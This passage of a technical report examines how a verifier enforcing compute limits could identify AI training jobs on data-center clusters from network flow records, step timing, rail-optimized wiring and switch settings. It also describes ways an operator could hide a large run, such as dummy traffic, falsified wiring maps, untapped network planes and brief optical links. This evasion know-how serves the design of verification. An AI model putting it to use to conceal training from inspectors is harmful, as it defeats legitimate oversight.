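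In a larger study, *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012) trained machine-learning models to recognize 29 programs from 1,681 logs. The best model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 88.3% for identifying the program behind individual log entries, not whole runs. Most errors were confusions between programs that do similar kinds of computation or use the same software library.

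Both studies show that traffic patterns can reveal what kind of program is running. Neither tested whether these patterns reveal where one job ends and another begins, because each log already covered a single known job. These methods might be more useful after a verifier has found the groups. The verifier could check whether a group that the operator declared as a climate simulation communicates like one. It could also look for supposedly unrelated groups with nearly identical patterns, which might be parts of one run or a legitimate sweep.

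There seems to be no published test of community detection, block models or minimum cuts for finding job boundaries on an AI training cluster. LLMPrism, which Jiang and colleagues tested on 2,880 accelerators, used only connections and server lists. Engineers use Louvain on related problems. *A Cascaded Graph Neural Network for Joint Root Cause Localization and Analysis* (2026), for example, applies it to microservices, the small programs that make up a larger application. Researchers could run a first test on Zhejiang Lab's public traffic records, but a convincing test would need jobs with large rings and multi-stage pipelines, which weight-based methods are most likely to split.

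## Grouping accelerators by shared timing

The methods described so far add up traffic over a minute or more and ignore when each transfer happened. Timing provides separate evidence, because accelerators training the same model have to keep pace with each other, while those in unrelated jobs don't. Two groups of accelerators that stay synchronized for hours may therefore belong to the same job, even if no recorded flow connects them.

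### Why traffic comes in bursts

In ordinary data-parallel training, every accelerator waits for the others' gradients at each step, so one slow accelerator delays the whole job. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 accelerators, and estimates that such delays made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower.

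Because the accelerators wait for each other, they compute together and then communicate together. In *CASSINI*, Rajasekaran, Ghobadi and Akella (2023) recorded the traffic of GPT-1, a small language model, training on four servers with data parallelism. The network was almost idle while the model processed the text and busy while the accelerators computed and combined gradients. Training a version of GPT-3 on eight servers with three kinds of parallelism produced six busy periods per step, but the pattern still repeated every step. Tensor parallelism between two servers kept the network busy for nearly the whole step, so the bursts were much less distinct.

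The cycle also shows up in the cluster's power draw. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large cluster can shed 80% to 95% of its electrical load in a fraction of a second. This drop recurs every few seconds, at the end of each training step.

A flow matrix covering a whole step leaves out timing. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Traffic Matrix*, give the example of a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 accelerators in four sections of a data center. Pipeline traffic leaves one section in bursts at a constant 800 Gbit/s. Data-parallel traffic rises and falls in increments, peaking at 1,600 Gbit/s, because the last pipeline stage finishes its gradients first and starts combining them before the other stages do. The matrix would be the same if all the stages had started at once or taken turns.

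### Finding training steps in flow records

LLMPrism finds jobs from connections and server lists, then uses timing to work out what is happening inside each job. For each pair of accelerators that communicate, it measures the gaps between successive flows. A pair might exchange a flow every 0.2 seconds for 3 seconds and then nothing for 7 seconds. The short gaps fall within a step, and the long gap separates that step from the next.

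LLMPrism finds the long gaps with *Bayesian online change-point detection*. The algorithm counts how many observations have passed since the pattern last changed. After each new gap, it calculates the probability that the pattern has just changed again, which would reset the count to zero. LLMPrism marks a step boundary when that probability exceeds 95%, so it doesn't need a fixed cutoff in seconds, which would have to differ between fast and slow jobs.

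The next stage separates pipeline pairs from data-parallel pairs by the sizes of their flows. Pipeline messages between two accelerators are all the same size, while data-parallel communication usually divides into flows of several sizes. For example:

| Pair | Flows in a typical step | Different sizes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 16 flows of 50 MB | 1 | Pipeline |
| C–D | 6 flows of 400 MB and 1 of 150 MB | 2 | Data-parallel |

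LLMPrism counts the different sizes in each step and takes the most common count over all steps, so an occasional lost or repeated packet doesn't change the answer. If that count is one, LLMPrism labels the pair as pipeline.

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, this rule identified every pipeline pair correctly but mislabeled some data-parallel pairs. LLMPrism corrects these errors by relying on the fact that if A and B belong to the same data-parallel group, and so do B and C, then A and C must as well. The program builds a graph of the data-parallel pairs and finds its connected components. If both ends of a pair labeled as pipeline fall in the same component, the program relabels the pair as data-parallel.

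The team tested the rule with and without the repair on five jobs of 1,024 accelerators whose configurations they knew. With one minute of data, the rule labeled 96.00% of communicating pairs correctly without the repair and 100% with it. With ten minutes of data, accuracy without the repair rose to 99.61%.

The repair has limits that these tests did not reveal. If a data-parallel group communicates in a single ring, the repair can fix one mislabeled pair but not two, because two gaps split the ring. If 4% of pairs were mislabeled at random, about 4% of eight-accelerator rings would have two or more errors, so the perfect score suggests that the groups had extra links or that the errors were not random. Mislabeling a pipeline pair as data-parallel would do more damage, because it would join two data-parallel groups and the repair would then relabel every other pipeline pair between them.

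Finally, LLMPrism reconstructs a timeline for each accelerator, treating the end of the data-parallel traffic as the end of the step. On one job of 1,024 accelerators, the timeline matched the training software's records to within 0.3%, or about 30 milliseconds in a ten-second step. That is precise enough to compare the timing of two groups. However, an operator could easily defeat the flow-size rule by varying the size of its pipeline messages.

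### Finding matching positions from throughput

SkeletonHunter, from Alibaba Cloud and Tsinghua University, uses less detailed data. It reads each network card's throughput once a second but doesn't record where the traffic goes. Liu and colleagues wanted to know which pairs of cards depended on each other so they could test only those connections for faults.

The system first applies a *short-time Fourier transform*, which cuts the throughput record into short windows and measures how strongly each frequency appears in each window. Cards in the same position in different copies of a model do the same work on different text, so their bursts have similar frequencies. SkeletonHunter then uses *hierarchical clustering*, which builds up groups by merging the most similar cards, under these constraints:

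- The groups should be as close to equal in size as possible.
- The average group size, rounded to a whole number, must divide the number of cards in the job.
- Two cards in the same server cannot be in the same group.

The size of the groups gives the data-parallel degree, or the number of copies of the model. For example, if a job with 512 accelerators divides into 64 groups of eight, it has eight copies of the model, each spread over 64 accelerators by tensor and pipeline parallelism. The system orders the pipeline stages by comparing the timing of their bursts, since the first stage always bursts before the second.

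With this method, SkeletonHunter needed only 2,593 probes per round for 2,048 cards, compared with an average of about 60,430 for testing every connection within a job. However, it started from a known list of each job's accelerators, and its published accuracy figures cover network failures, not the inferred groups.

A verifier could not simply run the same method on a whole building. Two customers training the same model on the same hardware would produce similar frequencies, so the method might put their accelerators in the same groups. The size constraints would also make little sense for a mixture of unrelated jobs. Liu and colleagues warn that even within a known job, the inference can fail if a customer is only debugging software or uses a new kind of parallelism.

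### Testing whether two groups stay in step

To decide whether two groups belong to the same job, a verifier needs to know whether their bursts keep a fixed relationship in time. There seems to be no published test of this on network traffic from separate AI jobs, but the procedure is simple:

1. Find the start of the main burst in each training step, for each group.
2. Measure the delay from each burst in one group to the next burst in the other. This delay is the *phase offset*.
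3. Check whether the two groups have the same average step length and whether the offset stays nearly constant.

Pipeline stages in the same job can start combining their gradients at different times, but the delay between them should be about the same in every step.

If two unrelated jobs have step lengths T₁ and T₂, one gains a full step on the other after

**T₁T₂ / |T₁ − T₂|**

For steps of 10.00 and 10.02 seconds, that is 5,010 seconds, or about 84 minutes. Suppose the offset is 3 seconds at the start:

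| Time | Offset if the groups are one job | Offset if they are two jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 10 minutes | 3.0 s | 4.2 s |
| 42 minutes | 3.0 s | 8.0 s |
| 84 minutes | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |

The drift is obvious after ten minutes. But a verifier who measured only at the start and after 84 minutes would see the same offset both times and might mistake the jobs for one, so the verifier should track the offset continuously.

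This test can work with byte totals alone if the verifier reads them often enough. In the earlier example, the totals for four accelerators fitted either one ring or two pairs. If the pairs were separate jobs, their bursts would gradually drift apart in time.

Similar step lengths are weak evidence that accelerators belong to the same job unless their steps also keep a fixed offset. Suppose a site runs 50 jobs with step lengths distributed uniformly at random between 5 and 30 seconds. About two of the 1,225 pairs of jobs would have step lengths within 0.02 seconds of each other by chance.

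The step length can also be hard to find because traffic patterns repeat within a step. In a 145-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues measured, each accelerator sent two blocks of traffic for every micro-batch (a small portion of the training batch), one during the forward pass through the model and one during the backward pass. With eight micro-batches, each step had 16 blocks. A verifier who mistook each block for a step could conclude that a group with mostly pipeline traffic was running far faster than a data-parallel group in the same job. The verifier should look for the longest repeating pattern and check whether one group's cycle fits a whole number of times into the other's.

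### Using irregular steps as evidence

Real steps vary in length, which makes the test more informative. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that small random variations add up over many steps. If each ten-second step varies by about 1%, the offset between two independent jobs would typically change by 2.7 seconds in an hour, even if their average step lengths were identical. Accelerators within a single job don't accumulate such offsets, because they wait for each other at every step.

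Longer slowdowns also help group accelerators. Kimpson and colleagues note that overheating accelerators and congested links can slow a run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. If a fault in one group stretches its steps from 10 seconds to 13, and the other group immediately slows by the same amount, the second group is probably waiting for the first. If this happens repeatedly, it is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

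A verifier should be more cautious about concluding that two groups are running the same job if something outside them slows both down. A stalled storage server could pause two unrelated jobs at once, and a limit on the building's power could slow them by similar amounts. Delays that clearly begin inside one group are better evidence of a shared job.

With many groups to compare, a verifier could borrow a statistic from power engineering. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, designed it to detect when data centers at different substations are working in step, and tested it on a simulated grid with three data centers. Their *synchronization index* is the share of all variation that one common pattern explains. Mathematically, it is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix divided by the sum of all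 the eigenvalues. If N groups vary equally and every pair has correlation ρ, the index is

**[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N**

For four groups, the index ranges from 0.25 if they are independent to 1 if they vary exactly together. Two unrelated jobs of two groups each would score 0.5, so after a middling score the verifier would have to compare the groups in pairs. Step lengths would be a better basis for the index than raw traffic, because pipeline stages in the same job can burst at different times.

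Even a perfect score would not prove that the groups were training a model. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a periodic signal reveals a schedule, and that other kinds of computing can have similar cycles.

### Identical jobs started together

A sweep is hard for this test to handle, because a developer might start dozens of copies of the same model at once on the same kind of accelerator. The copies' step lengths would be almost equal, and the offset between any two would start near zero.

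Speed differences between accelerators help to separate jobs. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) measured accelerators of the same model in several computing centers. On the Longhorn machine, 18% of the accelerators were 6% to 7% slower than the fastest at multiplying large matrices. *PAL* (2024) adds that such differences persist over time, so a slower job would fall steadily further behind a faster one.

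The differences between whole jobs are probably smaller. A job runs at the speed of its slowest accelerator, and about 96% of 16-accelerator jobs placed at random on Longhorn would include at least one of the slow ones, so most jobs would run at a similar, slow pace. If two jobs differed by only 0.01%, or a millisecond in a ten-second step, steady drift would take nearly three hours to change the offset between their steps by one second. Random variation would usually separate them sooner.

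A verifier should therefore watch a suspected sweep for several hours before merging its jobs. It also has to watch for restarts, because restarting all the experiments together resets their offsets to zero. If a controller does this every hour, the verifier should look for drift between restarts.

### Jobs that share a link

The test is more likely to fail when unrelated jobs compete for the same network link, because they then affect each other's timing. *Crux* (Cao, Guan and colleagues, 2024) studied an Alibaba cluster with more than 2,000 accelerators over two weeks in August 2023. It found that 36.3% of jobs, using 51% of the accelerators, were at risk of competing with other jobs, mostly for network links. In one experiment, a language model on 64 accelerators took 1.53 seconds per step by itself and 1.70 seconds when a smaller job shared some of its links.

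Ordinary competition for a shared link doesn't necessarily synchronize two jobs. If their step lengths differ, their bursts may overlap for a while, slowing both jobs, and then stop overlapping. A verifier might see both groups of accelerators slow down at regular intervals, which would suggest separate jobs on a shared link.

Some systems deliberately space out the bursts. Crux gives some jobs' traffic priority over others', which can stagger their transfers. CASSINI, a scheduler by Rajasekaran and colleagues, delays jobs so that one communicates while another computes. When two image-recognition jobs shared a link, delaying one by 120 milliseconds shortened the slower steps of both by a factor of 1.26.

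CASSINI plans the delays by wrapping time around a circle, so that each job's bursts always fall at the same angles. For jobs with steps of 40 and 60 milliseconds, the circle represents 120 milliseconds, the shortest time in which both complete a whole number of steps. The scheduler rotates one job's pattern until the bursts no longer overlap. If it succeeds, two unrelated jobs have a fixed phase relationship, and a verifier using timing alone could mistake them for one job.

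Jobs can also settle into shared timing without a central scheduler. *MLCC* (Zabreyko, Narang and colleagues, 2024) changed the rules senders follow on a congested link so that a job nearer the end of its burst sends faster. Over successive steps, this pushes the jobs' bursts apart. Six jobs sharing a link settled into a stable pattern in about 30 steps. In another test, two jobs that took about 600 and 680 milliseconds per step settled into a common cycle of 700 milliseconds. Those two jobs would pass both parts of the phase test even though they are unrelated.

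Three jobs that competed on different links also settled into one stable pattern. Two jobs might therefore lock together through a third, so checking that they share no link would not completely rule out locking. Very badly matched jobs never locked, and their timing kept shifting relative to each other. MLCC also has less effect on networks that use packet spraying, where many more jobs compete on each link.

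These experiments used 12 servers for MLCC and 24 for CASSINI, so it is unclear how often such locking would happen in a large data center. Where it does happen, a verifier can learn more from interruptions than from normal operation:

| Event | If the groups are one synchronous job | If they are two jobs locked by a shared link |
|---|---|---|
| One group pauses for a minute | The other soon stops too | The other continues, perhaps faster |
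| One group finishes for good | The other stops or restarts | The other returns to its natural step length |
| Their traffic moves to separate links | The offset stays nearly constant | The offset begins to drift |

Zabreyko and colleagues' experiments with artificial delays support this distinction. They made servers pause at random for 5% to 10% of a step. Frequent pauses broke the pattern for a few steps while the jobs competed for the link again, and then the jobs returned to a stable pattern. In a single synchronous job, the other accelerators would have waited for the delayed server.

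A verifier could also create an interruption by asking the operator to pause one of two supposedly separate jobs for two minutes. Pausing a job on 1,000 accelerators would lose about 33 accelerator-hours. If the other job's accelerators stopped as well, the operator would have to explain why. If they carried on, that would be good evidence of separate jobs, unless the operator had programmed two halves of a single job to train independently during a pause. Short notice would make this harder to prepare.

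### Asynchronous training and disguise

In *asynchronous* training, accelerators can continue without waiting for everyone else's updates, so groups in the same job may have no fixed timing offset. Lin and colleagues say that developers of large language models have not widely adopted this approach because they worry it makes models less accurate.

Reinforcement learning is a more common exception. The generating servers work at their own pace, so a phase test would probably separate them from the trainer and from each other, even though they all belong to the same job. The verifier could instead look for moments when many generators receive new weights together. Low-communication training poses a similar problem, because an hour-long test might include only one exchange between groups. Once the verifier has ruled out shared links, a fixed offset is therefore stronger evidence of a single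 job than a drifting offset is of separate jobs.

An operator might also try to disguise the timing. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways to hide training from a meter measuring a building's power use. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated their detector, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small training experiments, the variation also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

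Irregular steps could backfire against a phase test, because groups that still wait for each other will all have the same irregular pattern, which two unrelated jobs would be very unlikely to produce by chance. The operator would do better to fill the gaps between bursts with dummy traffic, so that every link always looks equally busy. A verifier with only byte totals might then learn nothing from timing, but one with full flow records could still see which accelerators exchanged data.

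## How rail-optimized networks and job placement change the graph

The shape of a communication graph depends on the training itself, the data center's wiring, and which accelerators each job runs on, so the same job can appear as one connected component, as eight, or not at all.

### How rails work

In a rail-optimized network with eight accelerators per server, accelerator 1 in every server connects to leaf switch 1, accelerator 2 to leaf 2, and so on, which creates eight rails. Spine switches connect the rails to each other.

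NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a chapter of a reference design from April 2026, applies this layout to 576 servers in eight units of 72. Within a unit, a message between two accelerators on the same rail passes through one switch. A message between rails or between units also passes through a spine switch.

This layout suits training because nearly all the traffic between servers can stay on the rails. For a GPT model with a trillion parameters, *Rail-only* calculated that communicating pairs in the same server exchange about 300 GB and those in different servers about 6 GB, all of it within rails. Engineers achieve this partly by putting neighboring pipeline stages at the same positions in different servers. An all-reduce that includes whole servers can also stay on the rails if it has three stages:

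1. The accelerators in each server add up their gradients, leaving each one with the server's total for an eighth of the parameters.
2. Each accelerator sums its eighth with the accelerators at the same position in other servers.
3. The accelerators in each server share the finished eighths with each other.

Only the second stage uses the scale-out network, where it consists of eight separate all-reduces, one per rail.

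Communication software can also turn a transfer between rails into a transfer along one rail. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, does this with a feature called PXN. Suppose accelerator 1 in server A has data for accelerator 4 in server B. Without PXN, the data passes through leaf 1, a spine switch and leaf 4. With PXN, accelerator 1 first writes the data over NVLink to accelerator 4 in server A. That accelerator's network card then sends it through leaf 4 to accelerator 4 in server B.

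The flow record would list a transfer between the two accelerators numbered 4, with no sign that the data came from accelerator 1. PXN can also combine up to eight messages for the same destination into one. The records therefore identify the communicating servers more reliably than the communicating accelerators.

The graph changes most for expert parallelism. *Rail-only* analyzes a model with 128 experts, each on its own accelerator, spread over 16 servers. Each accelerator has data for 127 others, including 120 in other servers. If the data first moves to the destination's rail inside the server, each accelerator sends data over the network to only 15 others. *Rail-only* estimates that this extra step makes the exchange 4.1% to 5.6% slower.

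### One job, eight components

A job that fills 64 servers and keeps its traffic within each rail appears as eight connected components of 64 accelerators each. A verifier who stopped at connected components would report eight jobs of 64 accelerators instead of one job of 512. LLMPrism therefore also joins components that use the same servers.

The rails also reduce the number of pairs to consider. SkeletonHunter, Alibaba's monitoring system, ignores pairs on different rails, which removes 87.5% of all pairs in a job. In a job with 512 accelerators, Liu and colleagues count 64 candidate partners for each accelerator, one per server including its own, but only nine are actual partners. Their example has eight copies of a model with eight pipeline stages each, so the nine are probably the seven counterparts in the other copies and one accelerator in each neighboring stage. If each all-reduce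 ran as a single ring, the flow records would show only four partners, two in the ring and two in the neighboring stages.

This regularity helps a verifier fill in missing records. In the earlier sampling example, the chance of missing a single 100 MB transfer was 47%. If two servers exchange 100 MB on each of their eight rails, the chance of missing all eight transfers is about 0.3%.

Comparing rails also helps to identify stray links. Suppose traffic on seven rails connects server 1 with server 2 and server 3 with server 4, while traffic on the eighth connects all four. The extra link could be a health check, but an operator could also use one rail to join two halves of a hidden run, so the verifier should measure the traffic on that rail before ignoring it. If each half has 64 servers with 400 Gbit/s network cards, a single rail could carry the 2 TB of 16-bit gradients for a trillion-parameter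 model in under a second.

Flows between rails also stand out and are worth investigating, but they have innocent explanations and are not evidence of wrongdoing. According to NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*, a guide to NCCL's settings, the library by default tries to use the same card position at both ends but allows different ones if that would be faster.

Some networks leave out the connections between rails. On such a network, a job that uses all eight rails always appears as at least eight components in the traffic graph. *Rail-only* estimates that removing the spine cuts network costs by 38% to 77%, and *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a working cluster with a rails-only layout. The AMD cluster also carries training data, checkpoints and management traffic on a physically separate network, so this traffic can't make separate jobs look like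 one on the training network.

### Placements that confuse server matching

LLMPrism's rule that server lists must match exactly works when each job fills its servers, but other placements can cause errors.

Suppose two jobs share two servers:

| | Accelerators 1–4 | Accelerators 5–8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Server 1** | Job X | Job Y |
| **Server 2** | Job X | Job Y |

Each rail has one pair of accelerators, and all eight pairs span servers 1 and 2. LLMPrism would therefore report one job of 16 accelerators instead of two jobs of 8. Similarly, two permitted jobs of 600 that shared 150 servers would look like the forbidden job of 1,200 in the earlier treaty example. Jiang and colleagues note that customers can run several jobs on the machines they rent.

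A single job can produce the same graph. In an example from NVIDIA, accelerators 1–4 of each server hold one copy of a model and accelerators 5–8 hold another. The two copies can combine their gradients inside each server, so the taps may record no link between the two sets of rails. An observer can't distinguish this job from two unrelated ones by their addresses, but usually can by their timing, because the two copies stay synchronized.

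The opposite error can occur when a job fills some of its servers only partly. Suppose a job uses all eight accelerators in servers 1 and 2 and four in server 3, and divides a model into five pipeline stages of four accelerators each:

| | Accelerators 1–4 | Accelerators 5–8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Server 1** | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
| **Server 2** | Stage 4 | Stage 3 |
| **Server 3** | Stage 5 | Not in the job |

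Stages 2 and 3 communicate over rails 5–8, which link servers 1 and 2. Stages 4 and 5 communicate over rails 1–4, as do stages 5 and 1, which must keep their copies of the word table identical. Rails 1–4 therefore link all three servers. The other traffic stays inside the servers. The two server lists share two of three servers, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/3, and LLMPrism would report separate jobs of 12 and 8 accelerators.

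Accepting a similarity of 2/3 would fix this error, but it would also merge two separate jobs of 12 and 8 GPUs with the same placement. The verifier can relax the rule with less risk for large jobs. If a job fills 100 servers and half of another, its rails span 100 or 101 servers, so their similarity is 0.99. A cutoff of 0.95 would keep this job whole and merge unrelated jobs only if they shared nearly all their servers.

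A job may also produce flows between rails when a group does not contain the same accelerators in every server. According to NVIDIA's guide, NCCL may then have to use different card positions. The flows between rails would help join the parts of the job.

Other accelerators look idle because all their partners are in the same server. A job that fits in one server is invisible to taps outside it, and part of a larger job can be too. Suppose one copy of a model runs on ten servers, with four pipeline stages in each server and two accelerators in each stage. The middle two stages in each server exchange data only with their neighbors inside it, so those accelerators, half of the job's 80, send nothing over the network.

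Here is how LLMPrism's method compares with the simpler one of treating each server as a single node:

| Real placement | Matching server lists | One node per server |
|---|---|---|
| Two jobs of 8 sharing two servers | One job of 16 | One job of 16 |
| One job of 20 on three servers | Jobs of 12 and 8 | One job of 24 |
| One job of 80 with silent middle stages | One job of 40 | One job of 80 |

Treating each server as a single node avoids mistakenly splitting one job into several and includes accelerators that show no network traffic. It can also include accelerators that aren't part of the job, but this is usually the less harmful error.

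Software can further weaken the pairing between a network card and its accelerator. On GB200 systems, NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.27.5* changes which card serves which accelerator from one communicating group to the next, to avoid unnecessary sharing. A card with no traffic therefore doesn't prove that the accelerator beside it is idle. The verifier should treat that accelerator's status as unknown until a power reading or another record establishes it.

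### What taps at leaf and spine switches record

In a rail-optimized network, taps on the links between servers and leaf switches record all traffic that enters the scale-out network. Taps on the links between leaves and spines record much less:

| Traffic between two accelerators | Leaf taps | Spine taps |
|---|---|---|
| In the same server | No | No |
| In different servers, on the same leaf | Yes | No |
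| On different rails, without PXN | Yes | Yes |
| In different units | Yes | Yes |

In NVIDIA's design, a job could fill a unit of 72 servers, or 576 accelerators, without sending anything through a spine switch. If a larger job spanned two units, spine taps would show that the units were working together, but would miss most of the links among the accelerators inside each one.

The largest job that can run without sending traffic past spine taps depends on the wiring. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes an alternative to rails in which all the accelerators in a server connect to one leaf switch in the same rack. This saves money on optical equipment because short copper cables can replace many of the fibers. Suppose each leaf has 128 ports at 400 Gbit/s, as on a switch that Cisco sells for AI clusters, and half of the ports face the servers. In this design, a job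 can use up to 64 accelerators without crossing the spine. With eight rails, eight leaves each connect to one accelerator in each of the same 64 servers, so the limit rises to 512.

Operators have ordinary reasons to pack jobs this way. For example, *InfiniteHBD* (2025) describes software that places jobs to minimize traffic between the switches at the top of each rack. In its tests, that traffic was close to zero when fewer than 7% of servers were faulty. So a lack of spine traffic often reflects good scheduling.

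Tapping the links between leaf and spine switches may not even be cheaper than tapping the links between servers and leaf switches. NVIDIA (2025) describes the training network for its DGX B300 servers as non-blocking, which means the leaf-to-spine links have as much total capacity as the server-to-leaf links. If all the links run at the same speed, a verifier needs about as many taps for either set.

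In some larger networks, the top layer has much less capacity and would need fewer taps, but those taps would miss even larger jobs. Patel and Nishball describe a possible design with four pods of 24,576 accelerators each and a seventh as much capacity between pods as within them. Taps between the pods would record no traffic from a job that used every accelerator in one pod.

The verifier may also need taps on the front-end network, which normally carries storage and outside traffic. Patel and Nishball report that one major company connected several groups of accelerators over this network during training, and that Google did the same for runs on more than one TPU pod. In this arrangement, each group first adds up its own gradients, then accelerators at matching positions in different groups exchange the totals over the front-end network. A verifier who tapped only the main training network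 would mistake each group for a separate job.

### Jobs that fit inside one rack

Larger scale-up domains make more jobs invisible. In Cisco's design for the GB300 NVL72, the rack's 72 accelerators are spread across 18 trays but need their scale-out network cards only to communicate with other racks. A training job that fits in one rack can therefore run without sending gradients or activations over the scale-out network.

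Such a rack can exceed a treaty threshold. MIRI's definition of a covered chip cluster starts above the computing capacity of 16 H100s, and the rack has 72 accelerators, each faster than an H100. One server can also exceed MIRI's memory limit of 1,280 GB, since NVIDIA lists 1,440 GB for the eight accelerators in a DGX B300. A verifier has to count hardware to find these clusters, because there may be no traffic between servers to record.

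One rack is still far too slow for the largest training runs. At H100 speed and 40% of peak performance, 72 accelerators would complete about 9 × 10^23 operations in a year, less than 1% of the 10^26 threshold in the revoked American order. GB300 accelerators are several times faster, but that would raise the figure to only a few percent. Scale-out taps are much more useful for enforcing high limits than low ones. A job that exceeds a limit of 1,000 accelerators needs at least 14 of these racks and has to communicate between them, while a job can exceed a limit of 50 inside one rack.

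In general, a verifier should match components by scale-up domain, which in a rack-scale system is the whole rack rather than a single tray. Suppose a job uses two full racks, and each accelerator exchanges gradients with its counterpart in the other rack. The taps record 72 pairs. If the verifier treats each tray as a server, each group of four pairs shares the same tray list, so matching produces 18 jobs of 8 accelerators. If it treats each rack as a server, it correctly finds one job of 144 accelerators.

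### Switches that add up gradients

Switches that sum gradients replace the ring with a star if the flow records list the switch as an endpoint. NVIDIA calls its version of this feature, for InfiniBand networks, SHARP. With four accelerators, the graph looks like this:

```
A       B
  \   /
  switch
  /   \
D       C
```

Summing in the switch also changes the traffic volume. In the earlier example, each accelerator sent 384 MB around the ring to sum 256 MB of gradients. When the switch does the sums, each accelerator sends 256 MB and receives 256 MB, regardless of how many take part.

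The star would look the same, with the same volumes, if A and B were one job and C and D another. To separate the jobs, the verifier needs the switch's record of which accelerators it is summing for, or timing precise enough to show that the two pairs send data at different moments. The problem won't arise in every cluster, because NCCL leaves the plug-in for this kind of reduction off by default, though an operator can turn it on with one setting.

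### Optical circuit switches

An optical circuit switch directs light from one fiber to another without reading the packets, so it can't produce flow records. However, its settings show which parts of the data center can communicate through it.

Ye and colleagues explain that operators are starting to connect pods of accelerators with these switches instead of spine switches. Changing a circuit takes tens of milliseconds, but the network equipment at each end needs several seconds to start using the new circuit. Since a training step often lasts only a few seconds, operators keep the circuits fixed during each step. They can choose how many circuits to put between each pair of pods by working out in advance what the job will need to send.

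The settings may therefore nearly mark a job's boundaries. For example, if circuits connect pods 1–4 to each other and pods 5–8 to each other, but no circuit or other network connects the two sets, no job can exchange data between them. Google uses optical circuit switches to connect racks of 64 TPUs, according to Patel and Nishball, so a group of 16 connected racks can hold a job of at most 1,024 TPUs. The settings give only an upper limit on job size, however, since several small jobs could run inside the same group or even share a circuit.

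A verifier might need settings from many switches. *RailX* (2025) proposes a network in which each group of chips has ports with numbered rails. Ports with the same rail number in a row or column of groups connect to the same optical switch, so the settings of one switch would cover only one rail in one row or column.

The verifier would also need a continuous log, because an operator could connect two groups briefly, exchange updates and then disconnect them. One 400 Gbit/s circuit could carry the 16-bit gradients of a trillion-parameter model in 40 seconds. With low-communication training, the groups might exchange updates once an hour, so a daily inspection would probably miss the connection.

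### Networks with several planes

Many recent AI clusters connect the same accelerators through two parallel networks, called planes, as in NVIDIA's 2025 design for DGX B300 servers. In the two-plane version of Cisco's GB300 design, each network card has one port on each plane, giving each rack 144 ports. @Scale's *Alibaba HPN* describes a two-plane network that connects 15,000 accelerators with two layers of switches, where a traditional design would need three.

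If the verifier treats each port as a separate endpoint, a job with eight rails and two planes can appear as 16 components, and each accelerator counts twice. The verifier can avoid this by treating each accelerator's two ports as one endpoint before building the graph.

Tapping only one plane is riskier. If the software splits every transfer evenly between the two planes, the taps record half of the traffic, which is enough to find the connections. But if it sends each flow over a single plane, the taps miss some connections completely. An operator could also deliberately keep a job's traffic on the untapped plane.

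### Which records a verifier would need

To interpret the graph, a verifier needs to know where each accelerator is and how it connects to the others. Schedulers already use some of this information to place jobs efficiently. NVIDIA's *Network Transport and Fabric Visibility*, part of its requirements for AI cloud providers, calls for an interface that lists the switches between each server and the core of the network and identifies the server's NVLink domain, if it has one. However, the requirements allow a listed "switch" to be a logical group instead of a physical device, so the verifier would have to compare the list with the actual equipment.

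| Record | Why the verifier needs it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring map | Assigns each port to an accelerator, server, rail and plane | Trace cables and send test messages |
| Scale-up domains | Show which accelerators can communicate out of sight of the taps | Inspect racks and measure speeds between accelerators |
| Switch settings | Identify optical circuits and groups whose gradients a switch sums | Compare continuous logs with test messages |
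| Scheduler log | Lists the accelerators and running times of each declared job | Compare with traffic and timing |

The wiring map is particularly important because a false one can hide a large job. Suppose 128 servers run one job of 1,024 accelerators while another 128 servers sit idle. If the operator's map swaps accelerators 5–8 between the two sets of servers, server matching will report two jobs of 512 accelerators each.

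An inspector could expose this lie by tracing the cables of a single server, because every server's entry would be wrong. If 5% of the entries in a map are false, checking 60 random cables gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if only eight out of 4,608 are false, the same check will miss them all about 90% of the time. Yet eight links at 800 Gbit/s each could carry the 16-bit gradients of a trillion-parameter model in 2.5 seconds.

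For a more complete check, the verifier can ask the operator to send a known message from each accelerator to another and see which taps record it. If a message arrives without appearing on any tap, either the two accelerators are in the same scale-up domain or the message took a path that the taps don't cover.

Scheduler logs are harder to verify. In NVIDIA's DGX B300 design, programs such as Slurm and Run:ai assign the work, but the operator controls them and could alter the logs. Traffic can reveal that a log is wrong if two groups listed as separate jobs are exchanging gradients, but it can't confirm how the operator divided a single server or rack among jobs, because the traffic that would show this never reaches the taps. An agreement could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring operators to assign whole scale-up domains to each job, although small jobs would then leave some accelerators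 unused.

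## Estimating the number of accelerators and the extent of the cluster

A verifier with a reliable wiring map can estimate how many accelerators a group of network endpoints represents, usually as a range. Each active network card normally belongs to at least one working accelerator, so the number of active cards is a lower bound. A job can't use more accelerators than its servers contain, so the total in those servers is an upper bound.

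The lower bound works best when each card serves one accelerator, which Liu and colleagues describe as typical of data centers built for language models. If each accelerator has two cards, the verifier must halve the card count. If two accelerators share a card, the bound still holds but could be half the true number of accelerators. The upper bound is loosest for rack-scale systems. A group with one active card in each of ten 72-accelerator racks could have anywhere from 10 to 720 accelerators.

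### A worked example

Suppose a brief sample of packets shows a group of 500 active network cards in 66 servers, each with eight accelerators and eight cards. The servers contain 528 accelerators, so the job has between 500 and 528. Of the 28 cards outside the group, 16 exchange data only with a different group. If each accelerator works on one job at a time, the upper bound falls to 512. The other 12 accelerators may be idle, they may exchange data only within their own server, or the sample may have missed their traffic.

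The structure of the job can narrow the range further. In a job that combines three kinds of parallelism,

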